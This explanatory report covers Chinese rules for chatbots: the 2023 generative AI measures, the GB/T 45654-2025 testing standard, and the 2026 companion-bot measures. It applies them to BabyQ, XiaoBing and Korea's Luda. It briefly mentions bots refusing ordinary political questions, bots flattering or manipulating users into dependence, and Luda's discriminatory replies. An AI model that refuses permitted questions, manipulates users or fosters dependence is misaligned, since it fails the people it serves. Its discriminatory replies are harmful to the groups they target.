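None of the rules from 2017 dealt specifically with a chatbot's answers, but the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services do. Regulators issued the measures on 10 July 2023, three months after a draft, and the measures took effect on 15 August, according to a 2023 commentary by the lawyer Chen Xiaoxia. They apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that only develops or uses such a system internally is exempt.

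Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values", the Party's official list of national and civic virtues. A service must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, undermines national unity, or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The article also bans false and harmful information.

The same article requires effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. This duty applies when the developer designs the algorithm and selects the training data, and while the service runs, so blocking discriminatory replies is not enough to comply. The rules also require lawfully obtained training data and, for personal information, consent or another legal basis.

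### The standard behind the rules

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for these broad duties. It took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the official filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion. CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

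The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and also a minimum number of keywords for each risk in the first two groups.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
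| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries in total, and the provider must update it weekly. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. Turing Robot's list in 2017 was ten times as long as today's minimum, but it didn't prevent BabyQ from answering "No".

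The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, put them to the model and check the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with keywords or a classifier. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

These tests apply to the model's original output, before any other processing. Turing Robot probably repaired its bot by putting a filter in front of it and leaving the bot itself unchanged, which would not improve the model's score.

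A provider must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a random sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, which covers the first four groups of risks. After filtering, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items or more must pass, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked automatically. These limits would not have kept Luda's hateful sentences out. In the invented example, where one sentence in 10,000 is hateful, 99.99% of the database would pass.

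The standard also limits unnecessary refusals. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and geography.

### Rules for human-like chatbots

China has also regulated chatbots as companions since 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the measures in April, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, factual questions, office work, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

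The measures repeat the political bans and add rules about the bot's relationship with the user. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), a bot must not injure a user's dignity through verbal abuse, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or flatter them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must tell all users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

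Two articles apply directly to learning from users. Article 11 requires providers to clean and label their training data and to prevent data poisoning. Article 16 prohibits training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or a law allows it. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* describes Article 16 as a ban on such training and omits the exceptions.

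Article 16 does not prohibit training on other conversations, but the standard requires a record of the user's authorisation and an easy way to opt out, for instance within four clicks of the main screen. Microsoft could therefore still reuse XiaoBing's chats if users agreed. The provider must also reassess the model after an important update. A company could then notice that users had changed a bot for the worse, although frequent small updates might each seem too minor to test.

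A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a human-like service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must send the report to the provincial internet regulator. App stores have to check these assessments and may refuse or remove an app. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider and order corrections. If the provider refuses to make them, or the case is serious, the authorities can stop the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed.

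Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars, argue that the measures define their central concepts poorly and leave the position of the regulated companies unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. BabyQ would have raised this problem, since Turing Robot developed it with Tencent and Tencent offered it to the public. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) adds that the required assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the risk that most sets these rules apart.

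### How companies reacted in 2026

The largest companies removed features before the rules took effect. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao dropped its user-built characters on 30 June, according to Just Security. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, said they would do the same. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that Qwen would remove its human-like characters on 10 July and Doubao on 15 July. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) dates both notices to 3 June, probably a mistake for 3 July.

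Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason, much as Tencent had spoken of adjustments in 2017. Lv reports that the companies were uncertain about the new rules because the authorities had not yet published detailed compliance standards. Outsiders could compare the 2026 notices with a published rule and its starting date, whereas in 2017 they had only the vague wording, which is compatible with an order, a precaution or a product decision.

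The shutdowns hurt users who had done nothing wrong. Some mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and others asked why the companies had not verified ages instead. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running, so some of the activity has probably moved elsewhere. Maoxiang's mode for minors leaves only four characters, all tutors, but Just Security notes that users can get round the age check with an adult's identity or phone number.

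### BabyQ's "No" under the current rules

If BabyQ were on QQ today and composed its own answers, the 2023 measures would apply to it. If it only selected stored sentences, its operator could argue that it was not generative. That argument would not work against the 2026 measures, which refer to AI in general. BabyQ might still be exempt from them, because they exclude factual answers unless the service also offers continuing emotional interaction. The 2026 measures would clearly cover XiaoBing, which had the persona of a teenage girl.

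If the rules apply, the checks on training data would probably miss the answer "No", because the word is harmless in almost every conversation. They might catch BabyQ's definition of patriotism, which mentions corrupt officials and oppressed citizens, because that text damages the national image wherever it appears.

A keyword filter would detect "Communist Party" in the question. But the standard allows a refusal only if a question is obviously extreme or obviously invites illegal content, and this question doesn't meet either condition. In August 2017 the repaired BabyQ replied "How about we change the topic", as SBS News' *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue* (2017) also reported. An assessor would probably count that as a refusal if the model produced it, though the case is less clear if a separate filter supplied it as a stock phrase. The bot might pass even if such replies counted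 as refusals. If the provider included only the minimum of 20 questions about China's political system among 500 that the bot should answer, refusing all 20 would give a refusal rate of 4%.

The hand-checked test is the first stage likely to expose the "No". A keyword search of the answer alone would find nothing, but an assessor who saw the question and answer together would almost certainly mark the answer as a violation of socialist core values. The assessor might not ask the question, however, because the test draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, so each has an even chance of being included. If it were asked, one bad answer would lower the bot's score by a tenth of a percentage point, and the bot may give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

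BabyQ could pass every test before release and still give the same answer that users screenshotted. The strictest duty would begin once the screenshot spread. Providers must employ staff to monitor the service, accept complaints from the public, deal promptly with safety problems and correct the model through further training. Turing Robot could no longer meet the standard with a filter alone. Article 8 of the 2026 measures would also prohibit the answer if officials judged it contrary to socialist core values, regardless of the bot's test results.

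### Speech rules in China, data rulings in South Korea

China now has detailed rules on what a chatbot may say, but they came after XiaoBing and BabyQ were withdrawn in 2017. Any decision on the two bots at the time would have had to rest on more general laws, and Chinese authorities published none. South Korea published a decision on how Scatter Lab had used people's messages, but no authority there ruled on Luda's remarks.

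Luda's replies would have faced more legal restrictions in China than in South Korea. Its remarks about disabled people would probably count as discrimination by health, and its racial slur as discrimination by ethnicity. Neither the 2023 measures nor the standard names sexual orientation, so the reply about lesbians would have to fall under sex or the standard's category for other discrimination. If the user was a lesbian, the 2026 ban on verbal abuse might also apply. South Korea's human rights commission dismissed the complaint about such replies without deciding whether they were discriminatory. But the Chinese rules also protect the Party from criticism, while Korean data protection law would not stop a chatbot from saying that it did not love the governing party.

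China and South Korea have more similar rules on data. Both generally require consent for training on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Scatter Lab's use of couples' messages would have broken the current Chinese standard too.

The larger difference is that anyone can learn where Luda's sentences came from, because the PIPC published its findings, while nobody outside the companies knows the source of BabyQ's "No". Under China's current rules, there would be records to answer that question, including safety assessments and logs, but the assessments go to the regulator and these measures do not require providers to publish them.
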